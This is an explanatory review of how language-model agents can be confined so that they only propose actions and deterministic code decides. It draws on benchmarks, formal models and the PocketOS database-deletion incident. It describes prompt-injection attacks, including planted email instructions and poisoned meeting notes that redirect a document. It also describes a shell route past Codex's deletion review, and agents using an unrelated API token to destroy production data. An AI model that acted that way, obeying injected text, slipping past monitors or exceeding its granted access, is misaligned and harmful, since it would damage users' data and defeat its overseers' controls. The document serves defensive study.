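# How useful language models remain when they may only propose and code decides

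## Language-model agents and the reasons to limit what they can do

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) to carry out tasks in other software. Besides answering questions like a chatbot, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, book a hotel or pay a bill. People give agents these powers so that they don't have to do the work themselves, but this also means that bad output can cause an agent to send an email or erase a disk.

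One response is to let the model propose actions but not carry them out. Deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, decides whether a proposal takes effect. Working out how much useful work an agent can still do under that restriction requires both argument and measurement, and both depend on how agents act.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own does nothing except emit text. The acting happens in a program wrapped around it, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe as a loop:

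1. The program assembles a conversation. It contains a system message, where the developer sets out how the agent should behave, and a user message with the task. Alongside these goes a description of the available tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "read calendar", with the arguments each one takes.
2. The model receives all this and emits text. The text is either an answer for the user or a request to call one of the tools, in a format that the program can recognise.
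3. If it is a request, the program runs the function with the arguments the model chose.
4. The program appends the result to the conversation and passes the whole thing, now longer, back to the model.

The loop ends when the model emits an answer instead of a request. It needs very little code. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a version in which the developer tells the model to write a line beginning "action:search_email" whenever it needs to search the mail. The developer also writes code that looks for that pattern, runs the search and puts the results in the next prompt. Willison's own implementation took a few dozen lines of Python.

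Step 3 matters most here because the model has requested something but nothing has happened yet. Costa and colleagues note that the application decides whether to run the call. Every agent therefore has a gap between request and effect, but the simplest agents don't use it. Their programs run any well-formed request the model makes.

Step 4 also poses a problem, because the program flattens the conversation into a single string before each query. The developer's rules, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email all reach the model as text. Each message is labelled with its source, but nothing forces the model to give the stranger's words less weight than the user's. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo*, language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

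### How agents go wrong

The simplest way for an agent to fail is to make a mistake. Costa and colleagues point out that even when all the data is trustworthy, models misinterpret what the user wanted or make tool calls the task didn't need, and the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a document, message or web page, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The attacker only has to send an email, and needs no password or access to the user's machine. Willison explains that filtering out anything that looks like a tool call doesn't help much, because the planted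 text is ordinary English and the model converts it into a valid call. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that a party with less authority tricks into misusing its own.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker and without misunderstanding its goal, by pursuing the task through means that nobody allowed. There is little evidence on how common this is. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The count shows that such actions happen, but it can't be turned into a rate without the number of agent runs, and "unrequested" could cover anything from an extra file to a serious breach.

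In practice, agents' mistakes and their use of unauthorized means occur together, as they did at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's coding agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a problem with its credentials, then found an API token in an unrelated file. An API token is a string of characters that software uses to prove it has permission to act. The agent used the token to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database.

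Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the deletion took about nine seconds and wiped the backups stored with the volume. Some rental firms could not find the records of people who had come to collect their cars. Chandler reports that PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, but Railway and PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, both told ABC that the data had been recovered. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS worked from the old backup until Railway recovered the rest, which is consistent with both accounts.

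When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote a long apology saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. If so, the deletion was an error. But the agent had also picked up a key that nobody gave it for this job and used it for a step that nobody asked for. The apology is too weak as evidence of why the agent made the call to show which description is better, because, as Live Science cautions, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. There is better evidence for the call itself, since Abdelwahab published the command on Railway's own blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

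There have been other incidents like the one at PocketOS. Chandler describes how developer Alexey Grigorev's coding agent deleted a course platform's production database in March 2026. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another agent had removed 48,000 files in under two minutes.

### Why a rule in the prompt is only a request

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. Computing reprints one, as the agent repeated it afterwards: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks. Read literally, this rule covers only git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The deletion went through a hosting company's interface, so the agent arguably kept to the letter of the rule. Prompt rules are weak in this respect because the writer has to foresee the action, and what the rule covers depends on how the model interprets it.

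A rule in the system message is part of the text that the model continues. It makes some outputs less likely, perhaps far less likely, but the code that runs tool calls doesn't check it. If the model emits a request to delete a volume, a basic agent deletes the volume, even if the system message forbids it. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026), a programmer's account of building a personal assistant, describes the problem as the control and the actor living in the same place. Lambert adds that such rules can also lose their effect when the program compresses a long conversation to fit the model's limits, or when the model takes a later remark as overriding an earlier instruction.

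A rule in the prompt is even less reliable against injection, because the model receives the attacker's text in the same string and may follow that instead. Willison listed system prompts, special delimiters around untrusted text and the use of AI to detect attacks among the defences that people had already tried and found lacking.

A better model might break the rules less often, but Crane, quoted by Live Science, answered that PocketOS had been running the best model the industry sold, with explicit safety rules in its configuration. Grigorev seems to have drawn a similar lesson from his own accident. According to Chandler, Grigorev left the agent as it was and added safeguards around it, with more backups, daily tests that they could be restored, and deletion protection in the infrastructure.

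Lambert's assistant is a small example of enforcement in code. Each tool can carry a read-only flag. When the model requests a tool without that flag, the server holds the call until the user confirms it, so no model output alone can change a record. Lambert accepts that this prevents the assistant from writing anything while it works unattended.

### Two principles from 1975

Computer security has long dealt with programs that nobody can fully trust. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Security courses still teach them from the original page, which Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces for students. Two of these principles underlie nearly everything that people now propose for agents.

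Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, the main benefit is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It doesn't require anyone to predict the error. The PocketOS token had far more access than its job required. Railway offers tokens restricted to a single project, or even to one environment within it, but Abdelwahab writes that this one had access to everything in the account, "the maximum access possible". If the token had been confined to staging, Railway would most likely have refused the request that resulted from the same bad guess.

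Complete mediation is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Code that intercepts every request and performs this check is called a reference monitor. No route may bypass the check. At Railway, an older route into the system bypassed a different safeguard. The dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older route deleted at once, and the agent used it. That route did check authority, and the request went through because the token was valid. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

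Agents are an awkward fit for the classical scheme. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that complete mediation needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An agent's request arrives with the user's credentials whether the idea came from the user, a wrong guess by the model or a sentence in a stranger's email. A check that tests only whether the user has permission will approve the request in all three cases.

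Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. Someone can write down in advance what a payroll program's job requires, but an agent gets its job in a sentence of English, and what the job requires often becomes clear only as the agent works. If its permissions are too narrow, it fails at things the user legitimately wanted. If they are too wide, the result is an incident like PocketOS. Any restriction therefore leaves some work unfinished, and comparing restrictions requires measuring how much.

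### Measuring usefulness

Much of this research uses the same benchmark, AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and made-up data, and gives the agent realistic tasks in them, such as counting today's appointments, paying the bill in a certain file, or reserving the cheapest of the top-rated hotels. Some tasks take up to 18 tool calls. The environment also lists attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, and marks places in the data where an attacker's text can go. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting.

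| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The collection has grown since: *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the number of pairs as over 900.

Ordinary code scores the agent on each task. A short function inspects the agent's answer and the state of the simulated world before and after the run, then returns yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

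The evaluation produces three numbers. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects despite an injection. Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose a test pairs each of 10 user tasks with each of 3 attacker goals, for 30 runs under attack. Without attacks, the agent completes 8 of the 10 tasks, so its utility is 80%. Under attack, it completes the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted in 18 runs, so its utility under attack is 60%. It does what the attacker wanted in 6 runs, so the attack success rate is 20%. In 4 of those 6 runs it also completes the user's task, but they don't count toward utility under attack. The two rates don't add up to 100% because the agent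 does neither in the remaining 6 runs.

An attack success rate means little by itself, because a program that refuses every tool call scores zero and is useless. Utility alone can mislead too, since a low score may reflect a weak model rather than the defence around it. The informative comparison is between the same model with and without the restriction.

The attack success rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against the next, so they made AgentDojo extensible instead of fixing a list of attacks. A rate of zero shows only that the tested attacks failed, and a guarantee has to come from an argument about the system's design. The rate also counts only injections, so an accident like the one at PocketOS would appear, at best, as a failed task.

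The errands are fairly simple. *AgentDyn*, a newer benchmark, has longer workflows, plans that must change along the way, and outside text with instructions the agent should follow. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a model that screens tool calls before they run, uses both benchmarks and treats AgentDyn as the more realistic one.

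## What it means to propose and not to act

Restricting an agent's actions requires deciding which of its steps count as actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through this with the example of a government revenue department where three agents handle citizens' complaints. The first agent reads a complaint and its attachments, the second looks up the file and drafts a response, and the third can update records and refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. One complaint has a scanned attachment containing hidden instructions, invisible to people but legible to the model, to issue a refund and close the file. The first agent summarises the attachment faithfully, the second treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund, and the third has the tool to pay it.

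Three events lie between the attachment and the payment. First, a model produces an output, the words "process the refund", which is only information. Next, a planning component makes a decision by adopting those words as its next step. Finally, a program takes an action by calling the payment tool with credentials that can move money. Darapaneni and colleagues want a separate control on each event. A program that passes the model's text straight to the tool merges all three and leaves nowhere to put a control.

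The action matters most because it is the hardest to undo. A program can discard an output or drop a decision before anyone outside notices. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on how agents should choose between candidate actions, uses "commit" to mean handing an action to the program that runs it, because nobody can withdraw the external effects after that. Authority is the power to bring about the action, so a model can write the output and even make the decision without having any.

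In the revenue department, Darapaneni and colleagues stop the refund by letting each agent pass on only the rights it holds. The second agent never held a right to pay, so it can't pass one to the third, and code blocks the payment without having to recognise an attack. The code also blocks the payment when the department really owes the citizen money, so a legitimate refund has to wait until the official in charge grants the right to pay it.

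### A formal version

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, put the arrangement in a form precise enough to support a theorem. It has four parts:

- a finite set A of action types, such as "send email" or "read document";
- a type system T for the parameters, which might require, for instance, that a recipient be an address;
- a set P of policy predicates, which are conditions that code can evaluate as true or false;
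- a function σ that takes an action type, its parameters and the context, and returns either allow or deny.

The context includes facts such as who the user is and which data the session may access. The function σ must be deterministic. The model proposes by writing a structured request of a type in A, and the reference monitor then decides by computing σ. If the result is allow, a trusted adapter translates the request into a real tool call. Otherwise nothing happens.

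Bhattarai and Vu illustrate this with a research assistant that has six action types. It can retrieve material, read a document, summarise one, write to memory, send email and declassify data (release it from a confidentiality restriction). Suppose the model proposes an email whose body contains text from a confidential file. Sending email belongs to A and the parameters have the right types, but a predicate forbids confidential content in an email unless a declassification came first, so σ returns deny. If the model proposes to delete the mailbox, the monitor can deny it without checking a predicate, because A contains no such type.

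The theorem assumes that σ is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action. Under these assumptions, no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of an action outside A, or of one for which σ returns deny. This follows almost directly from the premises, because every action goes through σ and the adapter runs only what σ allows. The conclusion holds even if the model's outputs are mistaken or entirely controlled by an attacker.

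For the same reason, the theorem doesn't describe how the model behaves. The model can keep proposing forbidden actions, and it can also propose harmful actions that the policy permits. Bhattarai and Vu accept this and note that a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. The deletion at PocketOS would have passed a σ that only tested whether the token was valid. To stop it, someone would have had to write a predicate against deleting live volumes or leave that type of action out of A.

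Determinism is also a weaker property than it may sound. The function σ computes its answer from the context it is given, and that context may be false. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets out a design for company software in which agents propose and a policy engine decides. It warns that an agent which falsifies the context it sends will get "a deterministic and false verdict".

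Some designs deliberately have code make decisions from a model's uncertain estimates. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026), a small IBM model booked meetings from requests that lacked up to four required details. With all four missing, the model succeeded in 10% of runs when it chose whether to book the meeting or ask a question. When it only estimated whether it had enough information, and a fixed rule made the choice, it succeeded in every run. So moving a decision into code can make a system more useful, at least with a small model and a simple choice. It doesn't protect against an attacker who can sway the estimate, because the code applies the same rule even when the estimate is wrong.

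### Every agent already only proposes

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses "proposes" for the model's part in the ordinary agent loop, and in that sense the agent at PocketOS only proposed to delete the database. The rule that a model "may only propose" therefore doesn't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. A σ that returns allow for every input is deterministic, contains no model and can mediate every action, so the theorem applies to it, yet every action in A that the model proposes is still carried out.

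Keeping A small doesn't necessarily help either. If one of its types is "run this shell command", with any text as the parameter, that one type can give access to files, databases, the network and cloud services. Bhattarai and Vu rule out such free-form execution. They answer the complaint that this is too restrictive by saying that whoever deploys the system can add a type for any legitimate use. This is true, but the deployer has to foresee those uses, and programmers give agents a shell partly for jobs that nobody listed in advance.

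Allowing a model only to propose actions restricts it only to the extent that the monitor can refuse them. Determining how much authority the model still has requires checking which effects it can still cause by any route.

### Counting what an agent can do alone

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) made such a count for three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group of parties that could bring it about, where a party is a person or a model that makes its own contribution. In their banking illustration, a clerk who can pay a client directly is a group of one. If the clerk can only request the payment and a reviewer has to approve it, paying the client takes both of them.

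Chen and colleagues worked from the products' source code and from test runs in controlled environments. They covered 13 configurations, nine of which appear here:

| Configuration | One party alone | Two parties together | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 523 |
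| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 62 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 62 |
| Codex, Ask for approval | 318 | 279 | 2 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 2 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary code doesn't count as a party. An outcome goes in the last column if a rule in code blocks every route to it, and in the middle column if the rule blocks every route only until somebody consents.

Gemini CLI's Default, Auto-edit and Yolo modes differ only in how often the user has to take part. The agent can reach the same 552 outcomes in all three, but 473 of them need the user in Default and only 7 do in Yolo. Plan mode removes the tool for running shell commands, so the agent can't ask the user to approve one. That leaves 76 outcomes, none of them deletions, which the agent reaches through built-in tools for things like reading files. It can bring about 69 of them alone and needs the user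 for the other 7.

OpenCode also has a Plan mode, but the agent can bring about 537 outcomes alone in it, as many as in Build mode, which is intended for doing the work. Plan mode blocks the usual tool for editing files but leaves the shell, which can also edit files, so a mode's name is evidently poor evidence of what an agent can do in it.

Chen and colleagues also give each party a score. An outcome counts 1 if the party can bring it about alone, ½ if the party needs one other party to do so, and 0 if the party can't contribute. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. Gemini CLI's main agent scores (79 + 473/2)/599, or about 0.53, in Default, 0.92 in Yolo and 0.12 in Plan.

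These numbers measure what is possible, not how likely or harmful it is, so reading a file counts the same as wiping a disk. If Chen and colleagues missed a route, the agents have more authority than the table shows. The middle column also treats all consent the same, whether or not the user reads a request before approving it.

### Guards, sandboxes and read-only assistants

Several other safeguards resemble this arrangement. A rule in the prompt is the easiest to tell apart, since no code enforces it.

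A second model acting as a guard is closer to this arrangement, because it can block a proposal before it takes effect. But it decides by interpreting text, and an attacker may have written some of that text. Bhattarai and Vu argue that any filter that judges by content alone must be open to forgery, because some content will always cross its learned decision boundary. They only sketch the proof, and it doesn't show how hard such content is to find. A good guard may stop nearly every attack in practice, but it can't provide the kind of guarantee that σ does.

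The AuthorityLens counts don't reflect this difference. In Codex, the user reviews requests under "Ask for approval" and a model reviews them under "Approve for me", but their rows in the table are identical. The method counts how many parties must agree and doesn't measure how easily someone could fool them.

A sandbox limits what a program can reach once it is running, whatever request started it. Chen and colleagues found a case that shows how this differs from a monitor. Codex sends certain deletion commands for review, but it checks a command only when the agent submits it as a new request. An agent can open a shell, which needs no review, and then pass the deletion to that shell as further input, which Codex doesn't check. The deletion then succeeds inside the project folder, but the sandbox still blocks it elsewhere. OpenCode's monitor had a comparable gap and no sandbox behind it,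 so files outside the folder were exposed as well. Chen and colleagues reported both problems to the developers in September 2026.

The sandbox is also deterministic code, and it caught what the monitor missed, but its policy is coarser. It can keep a program out of a folder or off the network, but if the task requires sending email, it can't distinguish the right email from the wrong one.

A read-only assistant is more restricted than the arrangement requires. A model that proposes can still bring about a payment if σ allows it, whereas a read-only assistant leaves every change to the user. Gemini CLI's Plan mode is nearly read-only. However, a model labelled read-only may still be able to change things. Codex's reviewing model runs under a read-only profile, yet Chen and colleagues found that it could bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. Of these, 104 were plain reads, but most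 of the rest changed something. In one, the reviewer undid uncommitted changes in a database through a connection that was already open, which the profile didn't prevent because it restricted writing to files.

### An experiment in separating duties

Accountants have long followed a rule called separation of duties, under which nobody both proposes and approves a sensitive operation. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a version for agents and measured what it prevents and its drawbacks. A planner drafts actions, and a policy gate (a reference monitor) marks each one as allow, ask or deny. An executor checks the approval again before running anything, and an auditor reviews the log.

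The test has 313 cases. In 54 the action is ordinary work, in 74 it is openly dangerous, and in 122 it is dangerous but disguised. Another 31 cases tamper with an approval, and 32 break some part of the system to test whether it then refuses to act. Jing ran eight variants, from direct execution with no gate to the full system inside a sandbox.

For comparison, Jing gave three commercial models a system prompt that required approval before any dangerous action, and asked each model to judge 150 of the cases five times each. Even with this rule in the prompt and the randomness setting at zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

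| System | Ordinary actions not carried out | Disguised dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule, Claude Opus 5 | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 89.8% (53 of 59) |
| Prompt rule, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% (0 of 30) | 94.9% (56 of 59) |
| Prompt rule, GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0 of 30) | 100% (59 of 59) |
| Gate and sandbox | 11.1% (6 of 54) | 7.7% (9 of 117) |

The prompt rules look worse here than they would if a person were there to answer confirmation requests. Jing counts a request for confirmation as if the action had gone ahead, assuming that an unattended agent approves its own requests. The model that was counted as letting everything through asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls. This way of counting also hides how often the models would interrupt a person on ordinary cases, where Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28% of its calls and DeepSeek's model in 63%.

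The gate is also only partly responsible for the result in the last row. Without a gate, 98.3% of the disguised actions succeeded. The full system without the sandbox still let 30.8% through, and adding the sandbox reduced this to 7.7%. Those last figures rest partly on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that properly tested it (7.6%) had an effect, but the simulation had predicted none of those 5.

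The system completed 48 of the 54 ordinary cases, or 88.9%, and wrongly refused the other six. With so few cases, the true rate of wrongful refusal could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 22%. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed writing in a smaller area than the gate did, so making the two areas match might recover some of the lost utility. Each of Jing's cases starts from an action that somebody has already formulated, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can work through a long task under these restrictions. The 88.9% therefore isn't comparable with utility on AgentDojo.

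### Three hard cases

An agent might write a script that a monitor approves an hour before it runs. In Jing's first version, the gate checked a description of the intended action, and the agent could change the script after approval. Two of seven such changes deleted a decoy file that Jing had planted as a test. Jing then tied each approval to the exact bytes of the script and made the executor check them again before running it, and none of the seven changes worked. Jing also found that an agent could reuse an old approval, so he made each one valid for a single run.

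Security engineers call the underlying problem "time of check to time of use". Matching the bytes brings the later run back under the monitor's control, but only partly, because a script that loads a file or web page when it starts can behave differently between runs even if its bytes are the same. The monitor doesn't inspect the data the script will load, so something else has to limit the effects, such as a sandbox or a check on each call the script makes.

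A search request seems like reading, but it sends the query to someone else's server, and the query can contain private data. *PROVISO* counts transmitting data as an external effect, and Bhattarai and Vu make retrieval an action type with the query as its parameter, so the search goes through the monitor, which can refuse it. But a query is free text, so any string passes the type check. A predicate that checks only this request also can't distinguish words from the user's question from words in a confidential file that the agent read earlier. Darapaneni and colleagues make the same point about a file-reading tool and an email-sending tool, which are harmless separately but can leak data together. To catch the leak, σ needs information about where the words came from.

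The hardest case is a misleading summary. A manager asks for a summary of a supplier's records, the model writes that the supplier passed its safety audit when it failed, and the manager signs the contract. In Bhattarai and Vu's scheme, summarising is an action type, so the monitor can check which document the model proposes to summarise and who will receive the answer, and can keep confidential sources from the wrong reader. It does not check whether the summary is true, and the signature never passes through it, because the manager signs on their own authority.

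### Advice as a form of influence

In *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services across the Edge–Cloud Continuum?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies of language models that help run cloud services, for example by choosing which machine runs a program or how to repair a fault. They call a model's role "decision-enabling" if the model supplies evidence, goals or candidates for a person or program to choose from, and "decision-direct" if it specifies the action itself. In either role, a person or another program may hold the right to select, authorise or execute the action.

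The systems that Wu and colleagues reviewed give models widely varying authority. In one, an operator describes where programs should run, and the model only turns this into preferences that a scheduler combines with its own scores. In another, the model writes a repair and a separate component applies it. ARM gives the model the most authority by letting it choose and start repairs through a restricted interface, though operators can require human approval for particular actions. TAR responds automatically to lower-risk security threats and passes higher-risk ones to experts. Wu and colleagues conclude that models' responsibility for decisions generally extends further than their authority.

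A model that can only propose can still have a good deal of influence. A person or program that picks from a model's list of candidates can't pick an option that the model left out. In a system called L2D2, the language model writes the reward function, the formula that a second program learns to maximise when it allocates computing resources. The second program makes every allocation. If the formula rewards the wrong thing, each allocation can still respect every capacity limit, and a monitor that checks only those limits would not refuse any of them.

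## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Besides checking a model's proposals, a system can control what the proposing model reads. If a stranger's text never reaches that model, the text can't lead it to propose anything.

However, most useful tasks involve text written by strangers. An assistant that can't read incoming email can't summarise or answer it. One family of designs therefore uses one model to read the email and gives the power to act only to a second model that doesn't read it.

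### Willison's two models

Willison proposed this split in April 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern". It has three parts:

- The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can use tools. It never receives untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages. It has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment.
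- The controller is ordinary software. It runs the tools, calls both models and stores the results.

The controller stores each result under a handle, a name such as `$VAR1` that stands for a piece of data. The planner can pass the handle on without seeing the data. Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The controller gives the request to the planner, which asks for the latest email.
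2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks for a quarantined summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller replaces the name with the real text, sends this to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting anything, and the planner, which has the tool, never receives the instruction. The worst result is therefore a bad summary.

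This works only if the quarantined model's free text never reaches the planner, because that text could carry the injection. Willison makes an exception for answers that code can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

The pattern also assumes that everything else the planner reads is trustworthy. A user who pastes text from a malicious website into a request unintentionally bypasses the split. The planner reads tool descriptions too, and Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models a reported attack in which a tool's supplier hid instructions in the description.

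The user is also at risk, because the controller shows them text that an attacker may have influenced. A summary might persuade the user to copy private data into a website, and its links or images can leak data unless the controller restricts them. Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner undoes the protection.

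### Sending Bob his document

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a further flaw, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the name of the document. The planner can do this in five calls, shown here with made-up function names:

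| The planner's call | What the quarantined model reads | What the planner gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `get_latest_notes()` | Nothing | `$NOTES` |
| `ask("Which document did Bob request?", $NOTES)` | The question and the full notes | `$NAME` |
| `ask("What is Bob's email address?", $NOTES)` | The question and the full notes | `$ADDRESS` |
| `fetch_document($NAME)` | Nothing | `$DOCUMENT` |
| `send_email(to=$ADDRESS, attachment=$DOCUMENT)` | Nothing | Confirmation that the email went out |

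Now suppose an attacker can write in the notes and adds an instruction to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model follows it, and the controller stores the attacker's address as `$ADDRESS`. The planner makes the same five calls as before, each a reasonable step toward what the user wanted, and the controller emails the document to the attacker. Since the document's name also comes from the notes, the attacker may even be able to choose which file to receive.

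The attacker still can't add a sixth call. This protection is called control-flow integrity, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines as the planner alone determining which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. The dual-model pattern provides it because nothing the attacker writes reaches the planner.

Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values inside the calls. Foerster and colleagues treat those under a separate property, data-flow security, which requires that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of a call or the values that a condition tests. If the planner had written "if the notes mention a deadline, mark the email as urgent", the attacker could also have decided whether the email was marked as urgent, but they couldn't have added a new branch to the plan.

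Checking the recipient's address would not close the gap, because a reply can leak private data even when it goes to the correct address. In Dongol's example, Alice's agent reads her private notes and an email from the attacker, asks the quarantined model to draft a reply from both, and sends the reply to the attacker, as the plan intends. An injection in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its draft. Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof, to prove that this is a leak.

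The proof's definition of a leak has to allow for intended disclosure, since Alice may well want an agent that sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference version that follows the same plan but has an honest quarantined model. An attack counts as a leak only if the attacker learns something that no input to the honest version would have revealed.

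The split limits what can influence the planner's proposals, but not which proposals take effect. To stop the email to the false Bob, a monitor needs a policy about where the address came from. The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL, a system that tags values for this purpose.

### Writing the whole program first

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the planner write a complete program before the system reads any data. The program is written in a restricted version of Python, which the researchers chose because language models write Python well. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which ext
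ends CaMeL's code, notes that the restrictions exclude arbitrary "while" loops and other constructs that make a program's possible paths hard to work out in advance.

The planner's part then ends, and an interpreter, a program that executes code piece by piece, takes over the controller's job. CaMeL's interpreter breaks the planner's program into a tree of operations, works through the tree and calls the tools itself. The program queries the quarantined model with an ordinary function call. Bob's errand would take five lines, one for each row of the table.

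The planner can also specify the type of answer it needs. If it requires an email address for Bob, the interpreter rejects a paragraph of text. This keeps out some injected content, but not the attacker's address, which is also a valid email address. The tags help only if somebody has written policies that use them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that without policies, CaMeL still separates the two models but doesn't check data flow.

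Because the full program exists in advance, people or software can also inspect it before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a model of every path it could take and test this against rules, for example that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner can receive that path as feedback and write a new program before any tool runs. The check treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

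The separation also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planner sees the user's request but not the emails or files. As the researchers Willison quotes note, extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and may run on the user's own computer.

### What the program must assume about unseen data

A program written in advance has to refer to results that don't exist yet. Suppose one line takes the start time of today's first meeting. The correct code for that line depends on whether the calendar tool returns a list or a single record, whether the field is called "start" or "start_time", and whether the time is a date object or plain text. An ordinary agent can read the output and adapt, but CaMeL's planner can't read it, so it needs an exact description of every tool's output beforehand.

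Developers often don't supply a return schema for their tools. According to *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), tool catalogues always name a tool's inputs but name its outputs only if the developer included this schema. Where it is missing, the paper's planning system infers likely outputs from naming conventions and documented connections between tools. It treats a field as available only once a response contains it.

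*PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which every step of a plan has declared input and output types. There are only five types, including a file path, a table of data, and a wildcard that matches anything. If one step's output doesn't match the next step's input, the system rejects the plan before running it.

A plan whose types match can still be wrong. While developing PlanCompiler, its builders found that a sorting step could silently return results in the wrong order because plans were allowed to leave out the sort direction. They made the direction compulsory so that the check would catch the omission.

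The planner must also anticipate every situation that calls for a different action. The AgentDojo benchmark makes this fairly easy, because its tools return structured data and its simulated settings have a limited number of states. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, with 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Four-fifths of the branches depended only on values inside the program, so the planner could list the cases without checking the outside world. Programs that operate a computer through its screen averaged about 40 branches.

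### Planning one step at a time

The planner can instead work step by step, as in an ordinary agent loop, with handles in place of the data. In the version Costa and colleagues describe, when a tool returns a result, the program stores it under a new name and adds only the name to the conversation. When the planner uses that name as an argument, the program replaces it with the real value just before making the call. The program can also prevent the planner from outputting names that don't exist.

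In one example, a user wants the top three emails sent to someone on Slack. The planner calls `read_emails(number=3)`, receives the name `#read_emails_0` and puts that name in the message field of its next call. The emails never enter the conversation, so this design also provides control-flow integrity.

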